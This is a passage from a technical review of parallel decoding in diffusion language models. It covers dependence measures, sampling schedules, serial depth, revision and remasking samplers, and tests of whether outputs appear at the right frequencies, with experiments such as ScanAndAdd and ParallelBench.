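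The unfavorable result uses a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes from token to token and determines which tokens can appear. The written tokens need not reveal the state, so even when a run of tokens is known, the text before it and the text after it may still depend on each other. Feng and colleagues construct a source of this kind, with a vocabulary of 16 tokens, for which the number of steps must grow in proportion to length. Below a certain number of steps per token, more than half the outputs are wrong, even if the model's predictions are nearly exact. In their experiments, diffusion models still wrote some invalid sequences with 2,048 steps, while the autoregressive models wrote none.

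This proves that some sources are hard, but many may be easier. It also does not settle whether a sampler could do better by choosing its positions.

Total variation distance is stricter than sequence error because it also counts wrong proportions. *Sharp Convergence Rates for Masked Diffusion Models* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study the Euler method, which divides generation into fixed time intervals and gives every masked position a chance of being filled in each one. In the worst case, an error of τ requires roughly length × log(vocabulary size) / τ steps, which is more than one per token. The First-Hitting Sampler, which fills one randomly chosen position at a time, takes exactly one step per token and adds no error to that of the model's predictions.

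### Dual total correlation

Total correlation measures the loss from writing everything at once, but it doesn't determine how many steps would avoid that loss. A second quantity, dual total correlation, helps to explain the difference:

DTC = H(x₁, …, xₙ) − Σ H(xᵢ | all the other tokens)

Each term in the sum is the uncertainty that remains about one token when all the others are known. For two positions, dual total correlation always equals total correlation, so both are 0.88 bits in the Harry Potter example. The two measures can differ greatly for longer texts.

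Suppose a text consists of n random bits that are all equal. Each bit has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does the whole text, so the total correlation is n − 1. Any bit is certain once the others are known, so the dual total correlation is 1 − 0 = 1.

Suppose instead that the bits must contain an even number of ones. Any n − 1 of them are free and determine the remaining one, so the text has an entropy of n − 1 bits. The total correlation is now 1 and the dual total correlation is n − 1.

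A sampler can write either text perfectly in two steps, but the schedules for the two texts are opposites. The table gives the share of valid outputs for ten bits.

| Schedule | All bits equal | Even number of ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All ten bits at once | 0.2% | 50% |
| One bit, then the other nine | 100% | 50% |
| Nine bits, then the last one | 0.4% | 100% |

If ten bits must all be equal, the first bit determines the other nine. With even parity, nine bits can take any values, and the tenth must make the number of 1s even. In both cases, the model gives every bit a 50 per cent chance of being 1 before the first step, so its predictions don't indicate which schedule to use.

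### Schedules for random positions

In *Optimal inference schedules for masked diffusion models*, Chen, Cong and Li (2025) calculate the exact expected error of any schedule that fixes the number of tokens per step and picks the positions at random. They define an information curve Z, where Zⱼ is the average information that j − 1 randomly chosen tokens give about another token. The curve starts at zero and never decreases.

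If a step begins with N tokens in place, every token it writes can use only the information in those N tokens. The fifth token of the step would have had four more to draw on if the sampler had written one at a time. The error adds up these missed amounts:

expected error = Σ (Zⱼ − Z_start(j)), summed over all n tokens

Here start(j) is the number of the first token in the same step as token j. The error is the area between the curve and a staircase below it, with one stair per step, so a large step adds no error where the curve is flat. Total correlation is the area under the curve, and dual total correlation is the area between the curve and its final height. The curve for equal bits jumps to 1 at the second token and stays there, while the curve for even parity stays at zero until the last token.

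Anyone who knew the curve could compute the best schedule, but a developer rarely does. Chen and colleagues therefore give schedules that require only an upper limit B on either the total correlation or the dual total correlation. To keep the error below ε, they take at most

2 + (1 + ln n) · (1 + ⌈B/ε⌉) steps

If the total correlation is small, each step fills a fixed fraction of the remaining masks, so the batches shrink. The schedule is reversed, with growing batches, if the dual total correlation is small. For 1,000 bits with even parity and a permitted error of 0.1 bits, the sampler writes 90 bits, then 82, then 75 and so on, and finishes in at most 88 steps. An earlier bound by Li and Cai grew with the sum of the two correlations, which is n in both examples, so it guaranteed no saving.

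Some ordinary texts should have a small dual total correlation. If a company picks one of eight letter templates and fills in details that are independent of one another, the dual total correlation is at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The sampler should start slowly, until the template is clear, and then speed up.

The limit B has to come from outside the sampler. Chen and colleagues prove this with texts that are either completely random or drawn from a Reed–Solomon code, in which any k tokens determine all the others but fewer than k reveal nothing about them. The sampler isn't given k, and until k tokens are in place, text from the code looks the same as random text. A step that crosses this threshold is therefore likely to produce text outside the code. Any sampler that handles all these sources needs a number of passes proportional to the length, even if it chooses its queries based on earlier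 answers.

Chen and colleagues suggest estimating the correlations from held-out text, or doubling the guess for B until the samples look coherent. Looking at samples only catches errors that the checker can recognize. Unequal bits are obvious at a glance, but the checker has to count the bits to notice that a string has the wrong parity.

### Serial depth

Random positions are often a poor choice. Wen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Serial Depth of Adaptive Parallel Sampling*, ask how few steps would suffice if the sampler could choose its positions as well as its batch sizes. The serial depth of a source p is

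D_ε(p) = the smallest average number of steps of any rule with D(p ‖ q) ≤ ε

where q is the distribution of the sampler's outputs and ε is the total error allowed for the whole text, in bits. The rule can choose the next positions according to the tokens already written, but it can't choose at random. The definition assumes exact predictions, and the rule can be designed with full knowledge of the source. A limit on ε also limits invalid outputs, since at least 2^(−ε) of the outputs must be valid. Half a bit of error allows up to 29 per cent to be invalid.

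| Source of n tokens | Steps required |
| --- | --- |
| Bits that are all equal, or have even parity | 2, with no error |
| Chain of bits in which neighbors tend to agree | about log₂ log₂ n |
| Running total of coin flips | order of log n |
| Bits of which exactly half are ones | order of log² n |
| √n blocks of √n bits, with a single 1 in each block | order of √n |
| Random ordering of n items | about 0.75n, for ε = 0.5 |

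The chain needs so few steps because its dependence fades with distance. Suppose it has 1,024 bits, each with a 95 per cent chance of matching the one before. The sampler first fills every 32nd position. These anchors are almost independent of one another, and they divide the chain into separate gaps. The sampler then fills the middle of every gap at once and repeats this with the smaller gaps that remain, finishing in six steps in total. The total error is 0.026 bits, compared with 93.8 bits when the same number of steps fills positions at random and 159.4 bits when it fills them in order of confidence.

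Similar schedules improve on Feng and colleagues' result for n-gram sources. If its predictions are exact, a sampler that repeatedly writes a short run of tokens in the middle of each gap can produce a 1,024-token text from a 3-gram source in 20 steps without error, so every output is valid.

Confidence ranking does badly on the chain because the model assigns the highest confidence to positions next to a written token. If the rule breaks ties from the left, it always chooses the next few consecutive bits, which depend strongly on one another. Wen and colleagues prove that it then needs at least n − ε/0.167 steps, or about 1,018 steps for 1,024 bits and an error of 1 bit. A tie rule that starts in the middle and works outwards takes about half as many steps with no error.

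Choosing good positions saves more steps than adapting to the tokens already written. For every source in the table, a list of positions fixed in advance achieves the number of steps shown. In a random ordering, the choice of positions makes no difference, because each written item rules out one option at every remaining position. To order 100 names with an error of half a bit, a sampler needs about 75 steps, and about 29% of the lists it produces still repeat a name.

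Wen and colleagues exclude random rules because such rules can lower the average number of steps while keeping the average error within budget. For example, a sampler could write the whole list at once 29 per cent of the time and one name at a time otherwise. It would average 71 steps and stay within the same error budget, although nearly all the lists it wrote at once would be invalid.

Serial depth is a lower bound on the number of steps any deterministic rule needs, and a practical sampler may need more. Reed–Solomon codes, for example, have a serial depth of at most two, because a sampler that knows the code can write k tokens in one step and the rest in the next. Chen and colleagues' result shows that a sampler without this knowledge may need a number of passes proportional to the length.

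### Five steps against eight

Wen and colleagues tested anchors on two pretrained models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. They took 512-token excerpts of code, dialogue, news, reports and Wikipedia text, and calculated the probability that each sampler would produce exactly that text. The anchor schedule took five steps, filling every 16th position first and then the middles of the gaps. It beat eight steps with random positions in every comparison, by an average of 0.03 to 0.41 bits per token depending on the model and type of text. It also did better with both models when they repeated the comparison on 4,096 new dialogues under a preregistered protocol. Five steps ran about 1.5 times as fast as eight.

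Confidence ranking scored 2.1 to 2.7 bits per token worse than choosing positions at random with the same batch sizes. When the sampler followed the same orders but wrote one token at a time, confidence ranking was slightly better than random. It does worse in parallel because it tends to put neighboring tokens in the same step.

These results favour anchors at a given speed, but writing in five steps can still cause large losses. On four of the five types of text, the anchor schedule lost 0.65 to 1.10 bits per token compared with writing one token at a time. That adds up to more than 330 bits over an excerpt, whereas the theory deals with total errors of around one bit. On school arithmetic, a similar schedule raised LLaDA's accuracy from 13.5 to 21.8 per cent, but the model reached 38.0 per cent when it wrote one token at a time.

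Part of the gap comes from errors in the model's predictions. Wen and colleagues show that low average error under random masking doesn't guarantee low error on the partial texts that a schedule produces. Prediction errors only add to the loss, so the minimum step counts still apply to trained models.

### One step count for every task

If a deployer uses the same number of steps for every task, the speed stays constant but the error can still vary from task to task. Suppose a masked model that can't revise its tokens writes 256 tokens in at most 48 steps, the limit Google recommends for DiffusionGemma. One user asks it to sort 256 names alphabetically, and another asks it to shuffle them. Each name is one token.

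The sorted list has only one correct answer, so its total correlation is zero and a model with exact predictions could write it in one step. For the shuffled list, Wen and colleagues' bound on random orderings implies that at most 48/256, or 19 per cent, of the outputs can be valid. The prompts are almost the same length and the outputs have the same format, so the deployer could not tell from either that the second task needs more steps.

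The entropy limit from the previous section would slow the sampler down for the shuffle, but also for 256 independent random digits, which need only one step.

If the model writes in blocks, a longer output takes more steps in total, but the share of valid outputs can still fall. If 99 per cent of blocks are correct and errors are independent, about 90 per cent of ten-block outputs are entirely correct. A deployer who needs whole outputs to be correct therefore has to choose the step count separately for each kind of task and test it at the longest length the product allows.

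## Whether revising written words repairs the errors

A sampler that can change words it has already written might correct its earlier errors, but whether it does depends on how it redraws the words. Suppose it has written "Harry Wars" and now redraws both words at once, each from its exact distribution given the other. The second word must be "Potter" because the first was "Harry", and the first must be "Star" because the second was "Wars", so the new text is "Star Potter". The next step turns this back into "Harry Wars", and the text alternates between these two errors forever.

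Redrawing only one word of "Harry Wars" repairs it immediately. Redrawing the first word gives "Star Wars", and redrawing the second gives "Harry Potter". This can also restore the right proportions of the two titles. If the sampler writes both words in parallel and then always redraws the second, the first word is "Harry" 70 per cent of the time and the second always matches it. But that takes two passes for two words, which is no faster than writing one word at a time.

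The sampler could also keep masking both words and filling them in again until they match. Each attempt produces a mixture with probability 0.42, so only about 1 per cent of texts are still mixtures after five attempts. However, "Harry Potter" then makes up 84 per cent of the finished answers instead of 70 per cent, because two independent draws are more likely to agree on the more common answer.

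### The independent parallel sampler and the k-Gibbs sampler

The general analysis comes from Li, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Generative Masked Language Modeling*. They treat revision as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next text depends only on the current one, and compare two ways of taking a step:

- The independent parallel sampler redraws every position at once, each from its distribution given all the other current tokens.
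- The k-Gibbs sampler picks k positions at random and redraws them from their joint distribution given the rest of the text.

On the two-word text, the independent parallel sampler alternates forever. The 1-Gibbs sampler redraws one word, and the 2-Gibbs sampler redraws both words together from the true distribution. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer that draws its tokens separately can only take steps in which the new tokens are independent given the current text. It can therefore run the 1-Gibbs sampler, but in general not the k-Gibbs sampler for k ≥ 2.

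The mixing time of a chain is the number of steps it needs, from any starting text, before the distribution of its text is close to its long-run distribution. One way to bound it is to find a constant C, called the Poincaré constant, such that the chi-squared divergence from the long-run distribution after t steps is at most e^(−2t/C) times its initial value. A smaller C means faster mixing, and redrawing k positions jointly makes C at least k times smaller than redrawing one. The independent parallel sampler may have no mixing time, because it can alternate between two texts without converging.

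Li and colleagues use an Ising model, a standard physics model in which each position holds +1 or −1, to prove how large the difference can be. In their model, a cluster of m positions is much more likely to agree than to disagree, and slightly more likely to agree on +1 than on −1. They compare the cluster to a group of words tied together by grammar. For example, the words might have to be all singular or all plural, and the all-singular version might be the better sentence.

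Suppose plural words start with a lead of at least two. Each position then has a plural majority among its neighbors, so it almost certainly becomes or stays plural. With probability at least 1 − δ, the independent parallel sampler remains on the plural side for at least

(δ/2) · e^c steps, where c ≈ 2(m/2 − 1)²/m

when the preference for agreement is very strong. For a cluster of 40 words and δ = 0.05, that is about 1.7 million steps. The k-Gibbs sampler can reach the all-singular version in one step with the same probability.

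This comparison heavily favors the k-Gibbs sampler. Its one-step result needs k to be close to the length of the text, so it draws nearly everything from the true joint distribution, which a parallel step cannot do. The independent parallel sampler does better here than on "Harry Wars" in one respect: when words disagree, it usually changes the minority to match the majority and reaches a consistent text, though not the better one. An even split is harder to resolve. If two of four words are singular and two are plural, two of the other three words are always of the opposite kind, so all four tend to swap at once.

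In a simulation with ten positions and a cluster of four, Li and colleagues started the k-Gibbs sampler and the independent parallel sampler in the less likely version. The k-Gibbs sampler often reached the more likely version within 1,000 steps, and sooner with larger k, but the independent parallel sampler never did.

### Refinement in machine translation

Practical refinement models match neither sampler exactly. Their developers train them to predict the whole text from a draft, and attention lets positions exchange information within a pass. The final draws are still separate, but the predictions can be better than the independent parallel sampler's.

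Li and colleagues tested such a model on translation between English and German, Romanian and Chinese. It started from random tokens and revised every position at each step. After four steps, its BLEU scores, which measure overlap with reference translations, were between 0.01 and 1.35 points below those of an autoregressive model. Six more steps changed them by at most 0.14 points. The extra steps raised its scores on BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, by 0.2 to 1.2 points, but they remained 1.1 to 2.0 points below the autoregressive model's.

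Dependence errors remained. The model immediately repeated a word at least twice as often as the autoregressive model, even though the sampler masked repeated tokens between steps and deleted any left at the end. Li and colleagues also tried several remasking schedules, with no visible effect on the results. Translation should be a favorable case for parallel writing, because the source sentence already determines much of the output.

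### Thousands of single-word revisions

Redrawing one word at a time fixes "Harry Wars", but longer texts can be harder to fix this way. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (Sana, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) studies BERT and similar models with the 1-Gibbs sampler, which physicists call Glauber dynamics. At each step, it masks one random position and redraws it from the model's prediction.

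The chain mixes fast if tokens have little influence on one another. The influence of position j on position i is the largest change, in total variation distance, that a different token at j can cause in the prediction at i. Let α be the sum of the influences on the most strongly influenced position. If α is below 1, two copies of the chain with different starting texts tend to grow more alike, and for a text of n tokens

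mixing time ≤ n/(1 − α) · (ln n + ln(1/ε))

where ε is the permitted distance from the long-run distribution. With n = 100, α = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 1,842 steps. Writing the text one token at a time would take 100, so even provably fast mixing may be too slow to be a useful way to generate text.

Strong local preferences can make the chain exponentially slow. Suppose the chain can leave a group of texts only by replacing the model's top token with one whose raw score is at least Δ lower. At temperature τ and with a vocabulary of V tokens, the probability of leaving the group in one step is at most V · e^(−Δ/τ). For V = 30,000 and Δ = 20, this bound is about one in 16,000 at temperature 1 and one in 8 trillion at temperature 0.5.

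In experiments, mixing became fast at much lower temperatures than the theory requires. On BERT, α was about 1.04 at temperature 10 and 0.94 at temperature 11, so fast mixing is guaranteed only above temperature 10. Sana and colleagues started pairs of chains from unrelated web passages on RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind, and counted the steps until both held the same text. The pairs went from not matching within 10,000 steps to matching quickly at temperatures of about 1.5 to 2, and somewhat higher for longer texts. They suggest that BERT mixes faster than the theory predicts because the chain soon leaves coherent text, and tokens in incoherent text influence one another less. If so, raising the temperature to speed up mixing also loses the coherence that revision was supposed to restore.

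At temperature 1, 30 chains of 10,000 steps on BERT fell into 17 traps, stretches in which the meaning of the text hardly changed. The traps lasted 671 steps on average, and the longest, a row of 15 full stops, lasted 4,950. Only four of the 17 met the exact condition of the slow-mixing theorem. For the full stops, the theorem guarantees only that mixing takes at least 0.014 steps, so it explains the mechanism but doesn't predict the durations. Stable text did not always make sense. One chain spent about 8,000 steps on a claim that ornamental guacamole in 20th-century England came with boiled cigars.

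Even a chain that mixes may settle on the wrong distribution. Sana and colleagues tested whether a model's predictions could all come from a single joint distribution. They chose two words in a text to replace and multiplied the model's probability ratios for the two replacements, once for each order of replacement. If the predictions came from a joint distribution, both orders would give the same product. In 300 random cases for each of five masked models, the products typically differed by a factor of about two. For these models, the long-run distribution therefore depends on the revision procedure and cannot be determined from the individual predictions alone.

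These experiments used models from the BERT family rather than large diffusion models, and ran far more steps than a product would. They give reason for caution about repeated revision in general, but they don't measure the error in a 48-step sampler.

### Texts that never occur in the data

A sampler that revises its text needs to know which words to change. Webb and colleagues prove that after an error the data may not determine this. For any position i, the probability of a text x is

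p(x) = p(all tokens except xᵢ) · p(xᵢ | all the other tokens)

If a text is impossible under the data distribution, an exact prediction at any position i gives the current token a probability of zero, as long as the other tokens can occur together. If they cannot, the data define no prediction for position i.

Suppose a text has four tokens that must all be equal, and the sampler has written "aaab". Masking the last token leaves "aaa", which is possible, so the model predicts "a" and gives "b" a probability of zero. Masking any one of the other tokens leaves "aab", which is impossible, so the model's prediction for that position is undefined. The sampler can therefore identify the last token as the one to change.

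Now suppose the model has written "aabb". Removing any one token leaves "aab" or "abb", both impossible, so the correct prediction is undefined at every position. A trained network will still produce probabilities there. Standard masked training uses only partly masked versions of real texts, so it never tests these probabilities, and two networks with perfect training scores could disagree completely about "aabb".

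The sampler can repair the text by masking the two "b"s, because the remaining "aa" determines both missing tokens. But if it masks one "a" and one "b", the remaining tokens still conflict. The theorem is about choosing which tokens to change, which the sampler has to do without guidance from the data.

Webb and colleagues go further and claim that when a step writes an entangled group, every resulting multi-position error leaves every position without a defined prediction. "Harry Wars" is a counterexample. Each word is possible on its own but rules out the other, so both positions have defined predictions, and both give the current word a probability of zero.

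Larger groups can also produce informative errors. If a sampler writes the four equal tokens in one step, choosing "a" or "b" with equal probability, 14 of the 16 outcomes are wrong. Eight of these have a single odd token, as in "aaab", and the other six are even splits. The same is true of Webb and colleagues' task with ten commands, two of them "add" and the rest "right". Writing all ten in one step gives the wrong number of "add"s 70 per cent of the time, but by their calculation, no position has a defined prediction in only 23 per cent of all outcomes. So the claim about entangled groups is too broad, although the theorem is correct.

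A sampler that changes several positions at once can still make errors when those positions are informative. Suppose it has written only one "add" in that task. The exact prediction at each of the nine "right" positions is "add", because the text needs one more. Changing any one of them would repair the text, but changing all nine gives ten "add"s and leaves no position with a defined prediction. If the sampler instead masks all nine and draws them again, it gets exactly one more "add" only 39 per cent of the time.

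Remasking can produce correct outputs when the sampler has enough steps. Webb and colleagues trained a small model on the task and sampled from it, remasking tokens in order of confidence. With 30 steps at temperature 0.5, all 2,000 samples were correct, but their tokens did not occur in the right proportions. Each text had 25 tokens, so writing one token at a time would have taken fewer steps.

### Pinned positions

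Revision also has trouble changing text that is already valid. Webb and colleagues call a position pinned if the other tokens allow only its current value. Both words of "Harry Potter" are pinned, so a sampler that redraws one of them from an exact prediction always gets the same word back and can never reach "Star Wars".

Longer texts have the same problem. Suppose a story names its heroine Anna in the first line and again in the last, and the two names must match. Redrawing either name gives "Anna" again. To rename her, the sampler must either pass through a story with two different names or mask both names and redraw them in one step, which can also produce a mismatch. In general, a step that changes a pinned position must either start from an impossible text or write an entangled group.

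More revision therefore won't reliably correct the proportions among valid texts. If early parallel steps produced "Harry Potter" too often, redrawing single words afterwards leaves the excess in place. The traps in BERT are a weaker version of the same effect, since the surrounding words make each current word much more likely than its alternatives. DiffusionGemma shows both self-correction and lock-in, as described in the section on intermediate states.

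Webb and colleagues do not calculate how far a remasking or uniform-state sampler ends up from the true distribution. Their results for uniform-state models apply to the final phase of generation, when the tokens that stay in place are already clean. They did not train a uniform-state model.

### Training on the model's own errors

A developer can train a model on texts that contain errors, so that its predictions on such texts are no longer arbitrary. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) do this in *DMax* with LLaDA-2.0-mini, a masked diffusion model. They mask each token of a training text with probability 0.75 and have the model fill all the masks at once by sampling from its predictions. They then train it to recover the original text from both the masked version and the filled-in draft.

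Training on random replacement tokens, the usual method for uniform-state models, worked much worse. It lowered accuracy from 92.6 to 68.7 per cent on GSM8K and from 80.6 to 23.4 per cent on the Python problems of MBPP. Having trained on errors unlike its own, the model failed to correct its real mistakes and kept changing correct tokens, so its text often oscillated within a block.

DMax also keeps its predictions soft between passes. It represents a written token by a blend of the token and the mask:

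input = π · (embedding of the top token) + (1 − π) · (embedding of the mask)

An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model, and π is the probability the previous pass assigned to the top token. A top token with a probability of 0.4 enters the next pass as a blend of 40 per cent token and 60 per cent mask, so the model can give it less weight than a token with a probability of 0.99. DMax also rescales the blend to a suitable length.

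The table gives accuracy on GSM8K for three confidence thresholds, with the average number of tokens per pass in brackets. At a threshold of 0, the model fills a whole block of 32 tokens in its first pass.

| Method | Threshold 0.95 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, no revision | 92.6% (2.04) | 78.0% (4.47) | 0.9% (7.86) |
| Trained on its own errors, with revision | 92.6% (2.95) | 90.1% (5.14) | 68.2% (5.89) |
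| Full DMax, with soft inputs | 93.3% (3.00) | 92.1% (5.48) | 90.4% (6.01) |

The right-hand column is the strongest evidence here that revision can repair the errors caused by parallel writing. The original model is almost useless when it writes a whole block at once. DMax scores within about two percentage points of the original's careful setting while writing three times as many tokens per pass. On MBPP, DMax scored 79.2 per cent at about six tokens per pass, compared with 2.3 per cent for the original at a similar rate.

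Both the soft inputs and the training are necessary. Without soft inputs, accuracy at a threshold of 0 reaches only 68.2 per cent, which Chen and colleagues attribute to correlated errors that are hard to correct by refinement. Soft inputs without the training reduce accuracy to zero at every threshold.

These results are limited evidence about control. Chen and colleagues trained separate models for mathematics and code, and the mathematics prompts included the GSM8K training set. Their benchmarks check the final answer or run the program, so they don't measure whether every sentence of the reasoning is consistent, or whether the model still produces different valid answers in the right proportions.

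Training on drafts also doesn't guarantee that the model can undo a mixture. Suppose both words of the Harry Potter text are masked and the model fills them independently. The draft "Harry Wars" is then equally likely whether the original was "Harry Potter" or "Star Wars". Because the draft contains no information about the original, the best prediction is the same as for two masks, with 0.7 for "Harry" and 0.7 for "Potter". Taking the top token at each position still repairs the text to "Harry Potter".

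The same rule fails if "Clone Wars" is also a possible answer, as in the earlier example where the top words were "Harry" and "Wars". Those are still the top words given the draft "Harry Wars", so a perfectly trained model would leave the mixture unchanged. This calculation applies to ordinary written tokens. With soft inputs, the outcome depends on how the network handles blends, which the training objective doesn't specify.

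### Soft tokens before writing

The soft tokens of Kawamura and colleagues act earlier than DMax, while positions are still unwritten, and need no extra training. In all four models tested, the next prediction was closer to a multiplicative average of the model's predictions for each candidate word, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities, than to an ordinary average. This suggests that soft tokens do more than preserve uncertainty, which is the usual explanation, because preserving uncertainty alone should produce the ordinary average.

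The choice of average matters when a position holds a mixture of words. Suppose the first position is "Harry" with weight 0.7 and "Star" with weight 0.3, and the model gives each one's matching second word a probability of 0.99. An ordinary average gives "Potter" a probability of 0.70, so the feedback changes almost nothing. A multiplicative average gives it 0.86, because it greatly lowers a word's probability when that word is very unlikely to follow one of the likely first words. The same happens at the other position, and the two predictions shift towards a matching pair.

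This leaves less to repair, but Kawamura and colleagues do not prove that repeated feedback removes every mixture.

### When to stop revising

Samplers often stop once the text stops changing. DMax ends a block when its top predictions stay the same for two passes in a row, or when every token has a probability above 0.9. In tests at a threshold of 0.5, the stability rule alone reached 92.1 per cent accuracy on GSM8K, the same as both rules together, so it is a good guide to when further passes stop helping.

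The second pass does not test whether the text is valid. In the "Clone Wars" example, the perfectly trained model would repeat "Harry Wars" on the second pass, and the sampler would accept it. A deployer who needs the two words to match has to check the finished text with a separate program or prevent the sampler from writing a mismatched pair.

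## Correct single outputs and a correct distribution of outputs

A model can write only valid texts and still write them in the wrong proportions. In the last section, a sampler masked both words of the Harry Potter text and refilled them until they matched. Almost all its answers were real titles, but 84 per cent of them were "Harry Potter" instead of the correct 70 per cent. Reading the answers one at a time would not reveal this error.

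A pre-release test can therefore check whether each output is valid and whether the outputs occur with the right frequencies. A programmer who wants one working function needs only valid outputs, but a hospital that generates 10,000 fictional patients to test its software also needs the right frequencies. If all the patients are plausible 40-year-olds, the hospital won't find out how the software handles newborns.

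Validity is easier to test than frequencies. A program checks each output against a rule, and if 2,000 outputs all pass, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 0.15 per cent. To test frequencies, the tester has to compare a collection of outputs with a distribution known in advance.

### Total variation distance and the noise floor

Total variation distance also measures how far a sampler's distribution is from the true one. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to each output. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outputs in common. For the sampler above, it is ½ (|0.70 − 0.84| + |0.30 − 0.16|) = 0.14.

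A tester has to estimate a sampler's probabilities from its samples, and even a perfect sampler usually won't write "Harry Potter" exactly 70 times in 100. The distance between a perfect sampler's observed frequencies and the true distribution averages about 0.04 with 100 samples and about 0.004 with 10,000. This average is the sampling-noise floor. A measured distance near the floor is consistent with a perfect sampler, while one far above it is evidence that the sampler's frequencies are wrong.

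Longer texts need a coarser comparison. If billions of texts are possible, two sets of 2,000 texts will usually have none in common, so the measured distance between them is 1 even when both sets come from the same source. The tester can instead compare counts of something that recurs, such as individual tokens.

### The ScanAndAdd experiment

The ten-command task from earlier sections is part of a larger task, ScanAndAdd, which Webb and colleagues built so they could calculate the true distribution exactly. Each text has 25 tokens: nine random digits, a three-digit answer, ten commands and three markers that separate the fields. Two of the commands are "add" and eight are "right", in random order. A read head starts at the first digit. "Right" moves it to the next digit, and "add" adds the digit under it to a total. Suppose the digits are 4 9 6 3 3 7 7 9 7 and the commands are "add", three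 "rights", "add" and five "rights". The head adds 4 and 3, so the answer is 007.

The 10⁹ strings of digits and 45 arrangements of the commands give 45 billion equally likely texts. The nine digits are independent while the answer is masked, so a sampler can write them all at once without distorting the distribution. Once the answer and the commands are in place, the two digits that the head reads must add up to the answer.

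Confidence ranking reverses this order. Before the sampler has written anything, an exact model gives the top token a probability of 1.00 at the answer's first digit, which is always zero, 0.80 at each command and 0.10 at each of the nine other digits. The sampler therefore writes these nine last, by which point two of them depend on each other. If the answer is 7, eight pairs of digits are possible, and writing both digits in one step gives the right total one time in eight. In 72 per cent of texts, these two digits then have higher confidence than the other seven, so the next parallel step writes this pair together. Trained models followed the predicted order. With 10 steps instead of 25, the sampler wrote the digits no earlier, but in larger groups.

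Webb and colleagues trained a small model with 4.75 million parameters and drew 2,000 texts at each setting. They pooled the tokens and measured how far their frequencies were from those in the training data. The noise floor for this distance is 0.0054. With remasking in order of confidence, a temperature of 0.5 and 30 steps, all 2,000 texts passed every test of single outputs. They were well-formed, correct, different from one another and possible under the true distribution. But the distance between their token frequencies and those in the training data was about 0.157, or 29 times the noise floor.

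The shift is larger than it looks from the figure of 0.157, because 14 of the 25 tokens are the same in every possible text (the markers, the command tokens and the zero at the start of the answer). All of the difference must come from the other 11 tokens, and more than a third of those would have to change to restore the right frequencies.

Webb and colleagues also tried orders set by hand. Several reached the noise floor, and in all of these the model wrote the nine digits together, then the commands one at a time, and the answer last. These orders had distances between 0.0050 and 0.0066, and 98.7 to 99.6 per cent of their texts were correct. Their token frequencies were not statistically distinguishable from those of a fresh sample of training data.

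### What caused the distortion

The figure of 29 does not isolate the harm from parallel writing. The sampler had more steps than tokens, and it used a temperature of 0.5, while the hand-set orders used 1.0. A temperature below 1 changes frequencies by itself because it makes likely tokens more likely. For example, the last digit of the answer should be even 60 per cent of the time, but an exact model sampling it first at a temperature of 0.5 would make it even 69 per cent of the time.

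The table gives the smallest distance that confidence ranking reached at each temperature, over schedules of 5 to 30 steps.

| Temperature | Smallest distance | Multiple of the floor | Correct texts at that setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.129 | 24 | 12.4% |
| 0.75 | 0.115 | 21 | 15.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.085 | 16 | 97.3% |
| 1.25 | 0.054 | 10 | 91.4% |
| 1.5 | 0.035 | 7 | 77.0% |

The row for temperature 1.0 is the fair comparison with the hand-set orders, and its error is still large, at 16 times the floor. Higher temperatures brought the frequencies closer to the data but also produced more wrong answers. A developer who tuned this sampler only for correctness would therefore move its outputs further from the right distribution.

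The distance was again about 29 times the floor when the sampler wrote the digits and commands one at a time, choosing each position by confidence and leaving the answer until last. This result is harder to blame on parallel writing. A likely cause is the way the sampler ranks tokens by confidence. Samplers of this kind often draw a token at every open position and keep the one to which the model gave the highest probability. If the model gives 3 a very slightly higher probability than the other digits, the sampler keeps a 3 whenever any position has drawn one. If such small differences put the ten digits in a fixed order, this selection alone would produce a distance of about 0.16, or 30 times the floor, close to what Webb and colleagues measured. Writing one token at a time preserves the frequencies only if the choice of position doesn't depend on the tokens just drawn.

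The order in which the sampler wrote the tokens also affected correctness. With one token per step, 98.9 per cent of texts were correct when the sampler wrote the answer last, but only 20.9 per cent when it wrote the answer before the commands. An exact model would be correct in either order. The trained model could add up two digits, but was much worse at finding commands that produced a total already written.

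### The limits of a synthetic task

The tests in ScanAndAdd can also miss errors, because pooling the tokens discards their positions. A sampler that always put the two "adds" in first and third place would produce only one of the 45 command arrangements, but it would shift the pooled frequencies by only about 0.004, which is below the floor. The measurement therefore shows that the hand-set orders have the right token frequencies, but not that their whole distribution is right.

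The correctness check is also incomplete. It recomputes the total but doesn't count the "adds", so a text with three "adds" and the right sum passes. When the sampler wrote all ten commands in one step, about 70 per cent of texts had the wrong number of "adds", matching the exact calculation. A tester can catch this kind of error without knowing the distribution, but only by writing a check for that particular rule.

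The experiment shows that a model can score perfectly on single outputs while producing them at badly wrong frequencies. Webb and colleagues don't claim to show how often this happens in ordinary language. They chose a task in which the independent tokens have the lowest confidence, which is the worst case for confidence ranking. They also didn't measure uniform-state models such as DiffusionGemma.

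### ParallelBench

For trained language models, the evidence about validity is better than the evidence about frequencies. *ParallelBench* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 17 tasks that are easy for people but have different amounts of dependence. Ten involve managing a queue of customers, five require a short piece of writing, and two are puzzles on a four-by-four grid.

Several of the tasks come in similar-looking pairs. In the first task of one pair, the model must replace the customer at a given place in a queue with a new person. The prompt determines every name in the answer, so the total correlation is zero. In the second task, the model must replace one customer chosen at random. Each name then depends on the others, because exactly one must change, and the total correlation approaches 1.44 bits as the queue grows. Another pair is Sudoku and Latin squares. A Sudoku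 has one solution, while a Latin square, which only forbids repeats in rows and columns, has many.

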